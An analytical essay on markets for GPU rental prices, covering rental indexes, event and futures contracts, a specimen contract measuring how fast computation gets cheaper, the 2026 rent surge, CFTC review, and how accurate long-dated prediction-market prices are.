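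A risk premium can also push a forward price away from the price people expect, as it can with an event contract. The direction depends on which side is more eager to fix a price. A cloud company with loans to repay might agree to sell computation for December 2027 at 57 cents even though it expects a price of 60, while an AI company worried about a shortage might pay 63. Those prices would imply halving times of 2.0 and 2.9 years, respectively, instead of 2.4. Choosing dates further apart doesn't help if the premium grows by 5% with every extra year, because the bias in the halving time then stays the same.

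Traders can limit the gap between gold's forward price and its current price by buying the metal now and storing it until the delivery date. Nobody can store an hour of GPU time, so traders can't tie next year's forward price to today's rent this way. The forward price depends instead on what people expect and on what they will pay for certainty.

Even an unbiased expected price can give a halving time that no trader believes. Suppose traders see a 50% chance that the cost will fall from 80 cents to 40 within a year, and a 50% chance that it won't fall at all. The expected price is 60 cents and the formula again gives 2.4 years, but the traders think the halving time will be either one year or infinite. A strike ladder avoids this mistake because each threshold for the later price corresponds to one halving time. The probability that the price ends up below a threshold is therefore also the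 probability that the halving time is shorter than the corresponding one.

The contract must also specify whether it uses the price on one day or an average over a longer period. Kalshi has done both. Its contract on the H100 for 10 April 2026 used the value at 5 p.m. that day, according to Octagon AI's *NVIDIA H100 SXM Compute Price Up or Down by Apr 10, 2026* (2026). A later contract used the H200's average rent over August (Fortune, 2026). An average is better for measuring a trend because one unusual day affects it much less.

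### Choosing the index

In March 2026, SemiAnalysis put the H100's rent at $2.80 an hour, while Kalshi's market, which uses Ornn's index, implied about $1.70. That gap is larger than the fall in computing costs that most forecasters would expect in a year. A contract must therefore name one rental index, a published average of what it costs to rent a given chip for an hour, and use it at both the start and the end of the period it covers.

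The indexes differ in what they average and whom they leave out. Trading Technologies (2026) lists most of the exchanges' choices, including those of CME Group, owner of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, and Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), owner of the New York Stock Exchange.

| Index | Main input | Contracts that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Ornn | Completed rental deals | Kalshi and Polymarket; ICE and Architect plan others |
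| Silicon Data | Rental listings | CME plans futures on the H100 and B200 |
| CF Benchmarks | On-demand listings from smaller clouds and marketplaces | None named; the index is a draft |
| SemiAnalysis composite | Collected rental prices, with surveys of contract prices for the H100 | None named |
| COIL | Prices of computing and connectivity, adjusted for energy | ICE plans futures |

*Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts* (Chowdhry, 2026) reports that, according to Ornn and ICE, Ornn's index was the first to use only recorded transactions. Such an index includes only prices that customers paid, not listed prices that may have attracted no customers. But most deals are private, so outsiders can't easily check the index's average.

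Silicon Data collects tens of thousands of listings every business day and filters out extreme ones, according to a third-party guide, *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*. Outsiders can see many such listings, but a cloud company can change its own. According to Larsen, Littman and colleagues (2026) in *Great Question. Let’s Break It Down*, the CFTC has asked what would stop a company from moving an index by adjusting its posted rate, shifting capacity between venues or timing its deals.

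CF Benchmarks' *CF H100 Neo-Cloud GPU Compute Index* (2026), a draft method, describes one set of defenses in detail. Every hour, the firm would collect listings from a panel of 15 providers and ignore any it had last retrieved more than 24 hours earlier. It would drop a provider whose average price had moved more than 33% since the last accepted figure, or was more than 60% above or below the panel's median. The remaining listings would count equally, except that no provider should have more than 25% of the total weight. If fewer than five providers were left, the firm would republish the previous value.

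These rules limit manipulation but don't prevent it. A provider with 25% of the weight and average prices could raise them all by 30%, pass the 33% test and lift the index by 7.5%. The cap can also fail, because CF Benchmarks applies it only once. Suppose five providers have 60, 20, 10, 5 and 5 listings. The rule cuts the largest provider's share from 60% to 25% and divides the excess among the others in proportion to their listings. The second provider's share then rises from 20% to 37.5%, above the 25% cap.

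SemiAnalysis gives more weight to hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, which CF Benchmarks leaves out. CME's planned contracts also leave them out, according to CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy*. SemiAnalysis also limits sudden changes in its inputs, which would frustrate a trader who wants to bet on shortages. Its composite for the H100 hardly moved in early 2026, even though on-demand H100s sold out in February and the typical range for longer contracts rose from $1.45–2.00 in December to $2.00–2.70 in March.

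Rents on longer contracts may show a trend better than on-demand rents do. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* introduces a separate index of one-year H100 contracts, which the firm builds from surveys of buyers and cloud companies and checks against transactions. A company planning a large training run is more likely to sign such a contract than to rent by the hour. However, traders have to trust the survey.

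### What the small print does to a price

Kalshi's event contracts add their own rules for rounding and revisions. The broker Robinhood, which offers event contracts from Kalshi and other exchanges, lists the terms of one that uses Ornn's figure in *Price of NVIDIA H100 SXM compute by Apr 30, 2026*. The exchange rounds the figure to two decimal places unless the contract says otherwise, and ignores revisions made after the contract expires. Winners can therefore be paid quickly, but the payout still depends on the original figure even if Ornn corrects an error in it the next day.

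Rounding can change a contract's outcome. The contract for 10 April had a threshold of $1.7717, according to Octagon AI. If Ornn had reported a rent of $1.774, which is above the threshold, the contract would still have paid No because the rent would have been rounded to $1.77.

The "no data" clause is more serious for a long contract. If Ornn publishes no figure for the period by the expiration date, every threshold resolves to No, however low it is. Suppose traders think there is a 5% chance that Ornn will have stopped publishing by then. A contract that pays if the rent is above 10 cents should then cost at most 95 cents, even if everyone is sure the rent will be higher. Someone reading the ladder in the usual way would mistake this for a 5% chance that the rent will fall to 10 cents or less.

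The terms also ban Ornn's employees and anyone with "material, non-public information" from trading. This protects ordinary traders, but people who negotiate large GPU deals may be unsure whether they can trade, and forecasters would most like the price to reflect what those people know.

The payoff on CME's planned futures changes with every cent of the settlement price, with no thresholds. Each contract covers 730 GPU-hours, about a month of one chip's time, according to CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026). If a trader buys at $2.50 per GPU-hour and the contract settles at $2.70, the trader gains 730 × $0.20, or $146. CME intends to list a contract for each of 36 consecutive months, which would give a forward curve almost three years long without the need to derive one from a ladder of threshold contracts. CME had planned to start on 5 October 2026,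 but the CFTC extended its review to 9 November, according to 金融界's *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变* (2026).

### One contract per chip, or one unit for all

Exchanges disagree about whether to list a separate contract for each chip or to define a universal unit of compute. Bulusu (2026), in *Kalshi backs tailored compute derivatives over universal units*, reports that Kalshi favors separate contracts for the H100, H200 and B200 because companies use these chips for different kinds of work. A company that rents H100s wants a contract that pays more when its own bill goes up. Finance Magnates' *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* likewise notes that a hedge can fail if its index doesn't follow the capacity the customer uses.

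Even one contract per chip may be too coarse for some customers. According to CCIR's figures, an H100 cost $2.57 an hour in one tier of data center and $6.88 in another on the same day. Cahill's *The Basis of Intelligence*, a law firm's note to clients, defines the unit by chip, location and level of service. But splitting the market this finely would leave few people to trade each contract. According to a report carried by the broker Webull, a futures market can work without identical units, as long as its benchmark moves closely with customers' costs.

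ICE plans to offer a universal unit as well as chip-specific contracts. Its partner NATIVX publishes the COIL index, which converts prices into "one stable unit" and removes regional differences in the cost of electricity, according to ICE (2026). The announcement doesn't give the index's formula, which is crucial for measuring how fast computing gets cheaper. Suppose a new chip does twice as much work for the same rent and electricity. The index should fall by half if the unit is an operation, but it won't change if the unit is a kilowatt-hour of computing.

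A contract could also track the price of tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. The CFTC mentions a contract on a fixed volume of tokens. The Innermost Loop's *The First Frontier AI Token Price Index*, whose author has a financial interest in Ornn, reports that Ornn already sells a token index. But token prices, like the price of a fixed task, can't isolate the hardware trend.

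For the next year or so, a forecaster could use chip-specific contracts by dividing each chip's forward rent by its speed and taking the lowest result for each date. This stops working when a new generation of chips arrives. CME's contracts would give a rent for the B200 in 2029, but the best chip of 2029 may not yet have a name, a published speed or a rental index. Kalshi's approach therefore suits companies that rent chips today, but a forecast over several years needs contracts written in a unit that also applies to future chips.

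### A specimen contract

The following contract would measure the halving time directly. It pays $1 if computation in the fourth quarter of 2029 costs less than *X* times what it cost in the fourth quarter of 2026, under these terms:

1. The cost of computation is the lowest cost of 10¹⁸ operations on any eligible chip.
2. The cost on each chip is its average hourly rent over the quarter, divided by the number of dense 16-bit operations it can perform in an hour and multiplied by 10¹⁸. The speed is the one its maker published at launch.
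3. A chip is eligible if its maker sells it for data centers and at least five unrelated companies rented it out on at least 60 days of the quarter.
4. All rents come from one named index provider, which must use the same method in both quarters.
5. The exchange adjusts the 2029 cost for American consumer price inflation since 2026.
6. If the provider stops publishing or changes its method, an independent firm named in the contract applies the old method. If it can't, the exchange pays every holder the contract's average price over the last 30 days of trading before the change.

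Since the two quarters are three years apart, each value of *X* corresponds to a halving time, by the formula *X* = 2^(−3/*h*).

| Threshold *X* | The contract pays if the halving time is shorter than |
|---|---|
| 0.125 | 1 year |
| 0.250 | 1.5 years |
| 0.354 | 2 years |
| 0.500 | 3 years |
| 0.595 | 4 years |
| 0.707 | 6 years |

If the contract at 0.354 costs 40 cents and the one at 0.500 costs 75, the prices imply a 35% chance of a halving time between two and three years. Traders bet on the ratio directly, so nobody has to combine two forward prices. The thresholds are far apart because traders neglect a series of contracts with too many thresholds. At one point Robinhood showed a price of 92 cents for a contract on an H100 rent above $1.95 and 63 cents for one on a rent above $1.91, though any rent above $1.95 is also above $1.91.

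The adjustment for inflation is small but worth including. With inflation of 3% a year, a computing cost that halves every two years after adjusting for inflation would take 2.2 years to halve in unadjusted dollars.

Scarcity remains the contract's main weakness. If a shortage raised rents by 30% in the last quarter of 2026 and had ended by 2029, a true halving time of 2.0 years would be measured as 1.6 years. Averaging rents over a whole year, or using the rents on one-year contracts instead of on-demand rents, would reduce the error. An exchange could also list a matching contract on purchase prices, and a large gap between the two would suggest that scarcity was affecting rents.

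The choice of 16-bit numbers will also become less suitable over time. If AI companies do most of their training with 8-bit or 4-bit numbers by 2029, chip makers will have concentrated on those formats, and the contract will miss part of the improvement. Allowing whichever format is "in common use" would fix that, but traders would have room to argue about what the phrase means, and a change of format could add a sudden jump.

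The contract is restricted to data-center chips because it might otherwise settle on a gaming chip that is cheap per operation but lacks the fast connections that a large training run needs. The requirement of five rental companies makes the price harder to manipulate, but it excludes chips that Google and Amazon design and rent out only through their own clouds. If those chips improve faster than Nvidia's, the contract will show a longer halving time than some of the largest AI companies experience.

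## What have the markets in GPU rental prices shown so far?

The price of renting Nvidia's AI chips rose steeply in 2026, although chips normally lose value as they age. Traders could bet on rental prices on Kalshi and Polymarket during the rise. Prices in these markets followed rental prices up, but there is little evidence that traders predicted the increase. So little money is at stake that nobody has much reason to do expensive research before betting. Larger American exchanges want to open bigger markets, but they were still waiting for approval in December 2026.

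### A very small market

Kalshi's contracts on GPU rents were trading by March 2026. In mid-July the exchange added forward curves, which an algorithm builds from weekly and monthly contracts, according to The Next Web. Traders can't buy or sell the curves, so anyone who wants to lock in a rent has to buy the underlying contracts. Markets Media reports that Kalshi offers the curves as a reference price for private deals. Polymarket opened its own markets on GPU rents in July as well.

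Denk and Shehdula (2026), in *Polymarket and Kalshi now predict future GPU rental prices*, compared trading on the two exchanges for the data firm Allium. Roberts (2026), in *Kalshi’s CEO is racing to build a futures market*, gives Allium's figures for trading up to 27 July. Kalshi's GPU markets had a notional volume of $4.4 million, and Polymarket's had $285,000. Notional volume counts each contract at the $1 it might pay, whatever the buyer paid for it. Traders still held about 517,000 contracts on Kalshi and about 130,000 shares on Polymarket, where the shares were backed by $125,000 in cash. By comparison, oil futures trade more than $70 billion a day.

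A company that rents 50,000 H200s at $5 an hour pays about $180 million a month. If every open contract on Kalshi had paid out to that company, it would have received about $517,000, enough for roughly two hours' rent. A well-informed trader could not have won more than that either, so one who spent $100,000 studying chip supply would have needed to win about a fifth of all the money at stake to break even.

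Markets on related questions were even smaller. By 19 August, traders had exchanged $13,000 in Kalshi's new markets on computer memory prices, according to Armani. Trading in contracts on Nvidia's data-center revenue and profit margin and on Broadcom's AI revenue had reached $124,000, compared with $230 million for contracts on company valuations.

### How far rents rose

GPU rental prices fell at the start of the year, then recovered at different times for different chips. By some point in the first quarter, the H100 and the B200 each cost about 23% less to rent than on 1 January, according to *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), a Russian news report on Ornn's data. The B200's price more than doubled between early March and late April, while the H100's stayed fairly steady until early May. The H200's price jumped at the end of May, then fell by about a quarter, and was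 rising again in October.

| Date in 2026 | H100 | H200 | B200 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early March | about $1.70 | $2.03 | $2.31 | Armani (H100, some time in March), Tunguz |
| Late April | – | $3.15 | $4.95 | Tunguz |
| 17 August | about $2.75 | $4.99 | $6.17 | Armani |
| 28 November | $2.95 | $6.88 | $9.52 | EconoTimes |

The H100 figures for March and August come from prices on Kalshi. The last row comes from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), which doesn't name the index behind its figures. Its H200 price is close to one that Ornn reported soon afterwards, but its B200 price is less certain because it would mean a rise of more than 50% since August.

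The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz used Ornn's data to measure the rise since January, but two news reports of its findings disagree. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gives increases of 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100. The Russian report gives 143%, 111% and 54%, and adds 9% for the A100. According to Asianet Newsable, rents were 9% to 143% higher than if each chip had lost value evenly over six years. The Russian report's lowest and highest figures are also 9% and 143%, so it may have presented this second comparison as the rise since January.

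The H100's dollar prices fit a 35% increase better than a 54% increase. If $1.70 was 23% below January's rent, the H100 started the year at about $2.20. A 35% increase would bring that to about $3.00, and a 54% increase to about $3.40. An index of completed deals stood at $2.74 in mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised rent in a sample of 36 listings that week was 29% higher, at $3.53.

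SemiAnalysis's composite index was already at $2.80 in March, so some of the H100's rise on Ornn's index may have been short-term rents catching up with what other customers were paying.

Most of the largest AI companies don't pay these hourly rents. They signed long contracts years ago, according to Smalera (2026) in *Kalshi priced compute. OpenAI’s exposure may be different*. But prices on long contracts rose too. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors in November that some customers were renewing multi-year leases on Hopper chips, the generation of the H100 and H200, at up to twice the original rent. She also said rent for the newer B300 was more than 60% above its launch level, as IT之家's *英伟达披露 GPU 租赁价格上涨* reports. Nvidia has an interest in presenting its chips as scarce, and "up to twice" describes the most extreme renewals, but the increase clearly wasn't limited to a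 few customers renting by the hour.

Chip rents rose partly because of demand, even as the price of having AI do a task fell. Kress said that the price of tokens had fallen by nearly 60% since May, which encouraged people to use more AI, and that the cloud companies' Nvidia chips were all in use. Supply also mattered. According to Armani, the bank J.P. Morgan calls memory the latest bottleneck in AI expansion and expects the price of DRAM, the main type of computer memory, to more than quintuple between the start of 2024 and the end of 2026.

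### Did traders see it coming?

Kalshi published its forward curves in July, after most of the spring rise in GPU rental prices, so they can't be tested against it. The weekly and monthly contracts were trading earlier, but the rental prices they implied rose along with Ornn's index. The contracts are a useful record of the rise, but they don't show that anybody predicted it.

Allium checked how close prices came to the final result. According to Roberts, two days before a contract closed, the rent implied by its price was typically still about 10% away from the rent it settled on. That is a poor result, because even while the B200's rent was doubling in spring, it rose by an average of only about 3% every two days. A 10% error would be even harder to explain for a contract on a monthly average, since 29 of the 31 days are already known by then. Rents on the last two days would have to be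 two and a half times the earlier average to move the result by 10%. Stale prices and widely spaced thresholds probably contributed more to the errors than surprising news did. In some weeks so few thresholds traded that Armani could not calculate an implied rent.

The forward curves that Kalshi published in the summer suggested that rents would stay fairly constant for up to a year. For an aging chip like the H200, a flat curve, taken literally, implies a worsening shortage. If the cost of computation halves every 1.7 years, as Epoch AI estimates, the best available computation gets about a third cheaper in a year. The H200 could then keep its rent only if customers were willing to pay 50% more for its work, relative to the best available price, than they do now.

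A simpler explanation is that traders didn't know where rents were going and stayed close to the current price. Denk and Shehdula set out to test whether early prices predicted final rents or mainly followed current ones. According to Roberts, the firm concluded that the contracts had yet to offer much insight into where rents were heading.

Later prices partly test the flat curve. The H200 cost $4.99 in mid-August, and late in the year Ornn put it at $6.53, according to Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*. A forecast of no change was therefore about 24% too low after roughly four months. The same forecast would have been good for the H100, which Kalshi's first curves didn't cover. Its rent was almost the same in October as in August, and only 7% higher in late November.

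In mid-August, Polymarket traders put a 60% chance on the H200's rent ending the year below $5.00 and a 65% chance on the B200's ending it below $6.00. Both thresholds were close to or slightly below the rent at the time, so traders thought a fall was somewhat more likely than a rise. They put only a 5% chance on the B200's rent falling below $3.50.

By late November the rental prices of both chips were well above these thresholds. The H200 would have to fall 23% from $6.53 to get below $5.00 by the end of December, which is possible, since it fell by about a quarter earlier in the year. If both chips stay above their thresholds, somebody who gave every rise a 50% chance will have beaten the market on both contracts. That wouldn't prove much, because events with a 35% or 40% chance often happen, and the same shortage raised both prices, so the two contracts amount to little more than one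 test. Traders were also right, at least up to November, that a collapse was unlikely.

A single supplier can change these odds. SpaceX rents out a lot of computing capacity, and Sen relays a SemiAnalysis report that SpaceX had cut its rents to smaller customers for Blackwell chips, the generation of the B200 and B300, from $15.00–15.50 an hour to $10–12. Anthropic had reportedly decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s, and SpaceX was offering them to new tenants for early 2027 at about $5 an hour. That offer is a kind of forward price, 23% below the current rent, although a customer who takes thousands of chips would expect a discount. Only a few people at the two companies could have known about the lease in August, when traders were pricing the H200's rent for the end of the year.

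### The regulator's doubts

This also worries the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which has to decide whether bigger exchanges can list futures on GPU rental prices. CME Group and Intercontinental Exchange announced plans to do so in May. The Commission published its request for public comment ten days after CME Group (2026) set its October starting date. Srinivasan (2026) reports that more than 100 responses had arrived by late October.

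American exchanges may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". The CFTC doubts whether a contract on GPU rental prices can meet this standard yet. Buyers and sellers negotiate most rentals privately, a few suppliers may have the power to set prices, and prices vary widely between providers and regions. The CFTC asks whether it should allow a contract to settle on data that it cannot observe or verify, and what to do if the companies best able to influence an index also supply the computing capacity.

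Futures large enough to be useful to AI companies would also give suppliers a better reason to cheat. A cloud company that had sold futures on a million GPU-hours, equivalent to renting out 700 chips for about two months, would gain $1 million for every dollar it pushed the index down at settlement. It could try to lower the index by renting out some of its chips cheaply while the index provider was collecting prices. At the end of July, a manipulator could have made about half that much from Kalshi's entire GPU market.

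When the Commission first extended its review, to 9 November, it told CME that the contracts raised "novel or complex" issues, according to 金融界. In November the Financial Times reported a further delay of at least 60 days, which would push the start of trading to early 2027 or later. An unnamed source said the regulator wanted more meetings with the companies that compile the indexes and wouldn't let pressure from Wall Street rush it, according to 聯合新聞網's account of the Financial Times report, *美期貨交易委員會延後核准算力期貨 交易所受挫*. The review of CME's contracts now runs to 8 January 2027, according to *Perpetuals.com and Compute Desk Bring Benchmark-Settled GPU Compute Futures* (2026), a company press release of 3 December.

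*CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026) reports that Terry Duffy, CME's chief executive, questioned why its contract needed such a long review when Kalshi already offers a similar product. His complaint has some force, because the Commission regulates both exchanges, and paying $1 or nothing does not make a contract safer if a cloud company can manipulate its index.

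The difference is how much damage a bad index could do. A buyer of a 30-cent Kalshi contract can lose at most 30 cents. Losses on a futures contract grow with every cent the rental price moves against the trader, and traders put up only part of the contract's value in advance. Darrell Duffie, a finance professor at Stanford, told Roberts that Kalshi has only a "narrow lane" in this business because it lacks the infrastructure and capital to transfer large risks safely. He expects established exchanges and big banks to dominate. Kalshi has hired Jeff Bandman, a former senior CFTC official, to run a futures division.

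Approval wouldn't guarantee success. Roberts recalls an exchange on the American West Coast that tried to create a futures market for almonds. Growers and buyers struggled to agree on a standard almond, and too few speculators took part. Computing also lacks an agreed standard, and rival benchmarks keep appearing. S&P Global Energy has begun publishing 16 daily price assessments for four Nvidia chips, in dollars per GPU-hour and per million output tokens.

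Futures on GPU rents are already trading in Europe. A venue regulated in Cyprus listed quarterly futures on the H100, H200, B200 and B300 on 3 December, according to Compute Desk (2026), which supplies the indexes. Only professional traders can take part. The indexes estimate the rent for a year of reserved capacity, while Kalshi uses hourly rents.

Compute Desk and its partner Perpetuals.com, which runs the trading technology, describe the data behind the indexes differently. Compute Desk mentions only verified private transactions, whereas Perpetuals.com says the indexes also include published prices. Traders need to know which description is right to judge how easily a supplier could move an index. Neither company has reported any trading volume, and Perpetuals.com had not yet earned any share of the trading fees.

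### A shortage of months and a trend of decades

The lowest cost of 10¹⁸ operations rose from 29 cents, on a B200 at early March's rents, to 83 cents, on an H100 at late November's. With these two prices, the formula for the halving time gives a cost that doubles about every six months, which would make computing about a million times more expensive in ten years if it were a trend.

Nobody expects this, because the chips have not become worse or much harder to make. In late November a B300 rented for $10.85 an hour. At that rent, an owner who paid the asking price of about $68,000 would recover it in under nine months of continuous use, before electricity and building costs. A chip that should last about six years can earn this much only while demand exceeds supply.

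Rents also indicate that memory is the scarce part of the chip. The H200 performs as many operations per second as the H100 and differs mainly in having more and faster memory. It rented for about a fifth more than the H100 in early March, and for 2.3 times as much in late November. Customers were evidently paying for memory, or for work that needs a lot of it. Rent per operation leaves out memory, so it makes the H200 look like very poor value.

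The shortage is the main fact about computing costs for anyone planning a training run in the next year. Between March and November, it undid the equivalent of two and a half years of progress at Epoch's rate. A company renting by the hour on a fixed budget could afford only about a third as much computation in November as in March.

The shortage mostly adds error to estimates of the long-run trend. If it doubles rents in the last quarter of 2026 and ends by 2029, the specimen contract above would show a halving time of 1.2 years when the true figure is 2.0. Using one-year rents might not help much, given what Kress said about renewals, and sellers can also raise purchase prices in a shortage.

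A longer period would reduce the error. Over 20 years, if the first date fell in normal times and the last in a shortage that tripled rents, a true halving time of 2.0 years would be measured as 2.4 years. But no exchange has listed contracts that run nearly that long. CME's plan for 36 monthly contracts would reach furthest, to about the end of 2029 if trading starts early in 2027. If one forecaster expects costs to halve every two years and another expects them to halve every three, their predictions of the price of computation at the end of 2029 would differ by a factor of only 1.4, whereas the price nearly tripled between March and November 2026.

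## Do market prices stay accurate when the payoff is years away?

Kalshi's prices forecast interest rates and inflation a few weeks or months ahead about as well as professional economists do. There is much less evidence about contracts that run for years, and most of it suggests that their prices drift towards 50%, so that unlikely events look more likely than they are. One reason is that a trader who corrects a long-dated price has to leave her money in the contract until it pays, and she may earn more from a government bond.

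### The record over weeks and months

Diercks and colleagues compared Kalshi's economic contracts with professional forecasts made since 2022. For each Federal Reserve meeting on interest rates, they used the prices of Kalshi's contracts at different rate levels to calculate a daily probability distribution, starting up to 160 days ahead. About 150 days before a meeting, Kalshi's forecasts had nearly the same average error as a New York Fed survey of professionals. On the day before each meeting, the median and most likely value of Kalshi's distribution were right every time, while futures on the same interest rate missed by 0.01 percentage points on average. The difference comes from one meeting, in September 2024, when cuts of a quarter point and half a point both seemed possible and Kalshi's traders correctly leaned towards half a point.

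Kalshi's median forecast on the day inflation figures came out missed the headline rate by an average of 0.063 percentage points, compared with 0.081 for Bloomberg's survey of economists. The two were about equally accurate for unemployment and for inflation without food and energy.

The paper also tests whether the market's whole probability distribution was accurate, both 28 days ahead and on the day. It mostly was, although low inflation and low unemployment happened slightly more often than prices implied. Traders may have paid a little extra for contracts that protected them against bad news.

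These conditions are close to ideal for a prediction market, because a government agency publishes the number on a known date and trading volume for a single Fed meeting has come close to 100 million. Kalshi's thinly traded GPU contracts were much less accurate, even two days before closing.

### Paying too much for unlikely outcomes

Kalshi's prices are less reliable for unlikely events, which matters for any contract on transformative AI in the next few years that trades at a few cents. *Makers and Takers* (Burgi, Deng and Whelan, 2025), published by the Centre for Economic Policy Research, examined more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts. Cheap contracts won far less often than their buyers needed to break even after fees, and those priced below 10 cents produced very large average losses. Expensive contracts won slightly more often than that threshold required. Economists call this the favorite–longshot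 bias, after the same pattern in horse racing.

Suppose a contract costs 5 cents and contracts like it pay out 3% of the time. The error is only 2 percentage points, but buyers lose 40% of their money on average, and anyone who reads the price as a probability overestimates the chance by two thirds.

The study separates "makers", who post offers, from "takers", who accept them. Makers did better, but both groups lost more on cheap contracts. Burgi and colleagues reproduce this pattern in a model where traders disagree modestly and slightly overestimate small probabilities, so the bias doesn't require traders to be foolish or to love gambling.

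Bartlett (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, found a related habit in 41.6 million Kalshi trades. Traders bet too much on Yes in markets that mostly end in No, and market makers profit from it. A contract on whether AGI will arrive by some date seems likely to attract the same kind of bet, because Yes is the more exciting side.

### Prices further from the payoff

Burgi and colleagues also found that prices on Kalshi become more accurate as a contract approaches closing. That would happen even in a perfect market, because news keeps arriving. A fairer test of long contracts is calibration, meaning whether events priced at 20 cents happen 20% of the time.

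The best-known test of how accuracy changes with time to expiry is by Page and Clemen (2013), who used more than 500,000 transactions in 1,787 markets on Intrade, an early online exchange. Maresca (2026) summarizes their results in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* Prices were reasonably well calibrated shortly before expiry. With more than 100 days to go, prices of 20 and 80 cents were off by 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points, with unlikely events priced too high and likely events too low.

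A much larger study finds the same tendency on today's exchanges. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, analyzed 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. For each subject and each length of time before closing, he fitted the equation

logit(probability) = *a* + *b* × logit(price)

where logit(*x*) is the logarithm of *x*/(1 − *x*), the odds. If *a* is zero and *b* is 1, prices match frequencies. If *b* is above 1, prices are too close to 50%. On Kalshi, the average value of *b* rose from 0.99 in the last hour to 1.32 more than a month before closing. Ignoring *a*, a value of 1.32 means that a contract at 10 cents wins only about 5% of the time, and one at 5 cents about 2%.

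The accuracy of prices depends on the subject as well as the time remaining. More than a month before resolution, *b* was 1.74 for sport and 1.73 for politics, but 1.20 for finance and 0.96 for entertainment. Political prices were too close to 50% at almost every distance, whereas sports prices were nearly right in the last two days. These figures don't show which value would apply to AI, because Le's model predicts poorly for subjects it hasn't seen, and technology launches fall into the large "other" category that he left out of his comparison of the two exchanges.

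*Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) finds that sports contracts are well calibrated in the middle of their lives and less well calibrated close to settlement, so the error does not always grow steadily with the time left until settlement.

Intrade's and Kalshi's records provide little evidence about how accurate prices are five or ten years before a payoff. Le's longest category combines all periods of a month or more, and since Kalshi opened in 2021, none of its contracts in his data can have run for even five years. When Maresca extended Page and Clemen's fitted model to two years, it gave errors of more than 30 percentage points for events with a true probability of 5% or 95%. He considers errors that large implausible. For longer periods, we have to reason about accuracy from what traders could gain.

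### The cost of waiting

Suppose a contract pays $1 in five years if some event happens, and a trader knows that the event's true probability is *p*. Instead of the contract, she could buy a bond that pays 4% a year. About 82 cents in the bond would grow to a dollar in five years, so a dollar that arrives in five years is worth about 82 cents today. This ratio, 1/1.04⁵ ≈ 0.82, is the discount factor, *d*.

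A Yes contract is worth *p* × *d* to her today, so she buys only below that price. A No contract is worth (1 − *p*) × *d*. If Yes costs *y*, No costs 1 − *y*, so buying No makes sense only when 1 − *y* is less than (1 − *p*) × *d*, which means

*y* > 1 − (1 − *p*) × *d*

Suppose Yes has probability *p*, and a bond that pays $1 when the market settles costs *d* dollars today. If the price of Yes is between *p* × *d* and 1 − (1 − *p*) × *d*, the bond has a higher expected return than either side of the bet. This range, called the no-trade band, is 1 − *d* wide whatever the probability. With *p* at 2%, five years to wait and 4% annual interest, it runs from 1.6 to 19.5 cents. The price could therefore stay at 15 cents for years even if everyone who had studied the question knew that the chance was 2%.

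The width comes from the money that the two sides put up together. They pay in $1 today and get back $1 in five years, which is worth only 82 cents now, so together they lose 18 cents. Both can expect to beat the bond only if they disagree enough to make up for that loss. If the buyer of Yes puts the probability at *q* and the buyer of No puts it at *r*, a price that suits both exists only when *q* − *r* is greater than (1 − *d*)/*d*, which is 22 percentage points over five years.

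| Years until payment | Band if the true probability is 2% | Band if it is 50% | Disagreement needed for a trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 to 5.8 cents | 48.1 to 51.9 cents | 4 points |
| 2 | 1.8 to 9.4 cents | 46.2 to 53.8 cents | 8 points |
| 5 | 1.6 to 19.5 cents | 41.1 to 58.9 cents | 22 points |
| 10 | 1.4 to 33.8 cents | 33.8 to 66.2 cents | 48 points |
| 20 | 0.9 to 55.3 cents | 22.8 to 77.2 cents | impossible |

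When the payoff is more than about 18 years away, a dollar paid at the end is worth less than 50 cents today. Even if one trader is certain that transformative AI will have arrived by then and another is certain that it won't have, there is no price at which both would expect to beat the bond.

For a 2% event, nearly all of the band lies above the true probability, so the price can be much too high but only slightly too low. Antweiler (2012), whose model Maresca extends, explains the same asymmetry by how much money each side must put up. At around 20 cents, a buyer of Yes earns a return of 11% if the price is 2 cents too low, but a buyer of No earns only 2.5% if it is 2 cents too high, because she has to put up about 80 cents. More people therefore correct a low price than a high one. Above 50 cents the opposite happens, so long-dated prices drift towards 50 cents from both sides. In Maresca's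 version of the model, an event with a 5% chance trades at about 11 cents when the payoff is two years away.

A wrong price can persist anywhere in the band, and where it falls depends on who trades. An enthusiast who puts the chance at 20% would pay up to 16 cents for the five-year contract, and a well-informed trader would do better buying the bond than selling her the contract. If there are no enthusiasts, the price may stay close to 2 cents.

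A trader can sell her contract before the five years are up, but that doesn't remove the problem. Suppose she buys No when Yes is at the top of the band, and the price of Yes then follows the top of the band down as the years pass. Whenever she sells, she will have earned 4% a year, the same as the bond. She earns more only if other traders correct the price sooner, and each of them faces the same choice between the contract and the bond.

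### Interest on stakes

An exchange can narrow the band by paying interest on the money traders have put up. Kalshi began doing so in October 2024 at 4.05%, and by early December 2026 the rate was 3.50%. It pays interest on both cash and open positions, to US customers who keep an average of at least $250 in their accounts. Polymarket pays 4.00%, but only in markets it selects. Its March 2026 list contained 13 events, including the 2028 presidential election and a ceasefire in Ukraine, but none about AI.

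The width of the band depends on the gap between this interest and what the trader could earn elsewhere. If the bond pays 4% and the exchange pays 3.50%, waiting costs her about half a percent a year, and the five-year band for a 2% event narrows to between 2.0 and 4.3 cents. The exchange pays interest on the market value of each position, so most of it goes to traders with more money tied up. A trader with 100 No contracts at 98 cents receives about $3.43 a year, while one with 100 Yes contracts at 2 cents receives 7 cents.

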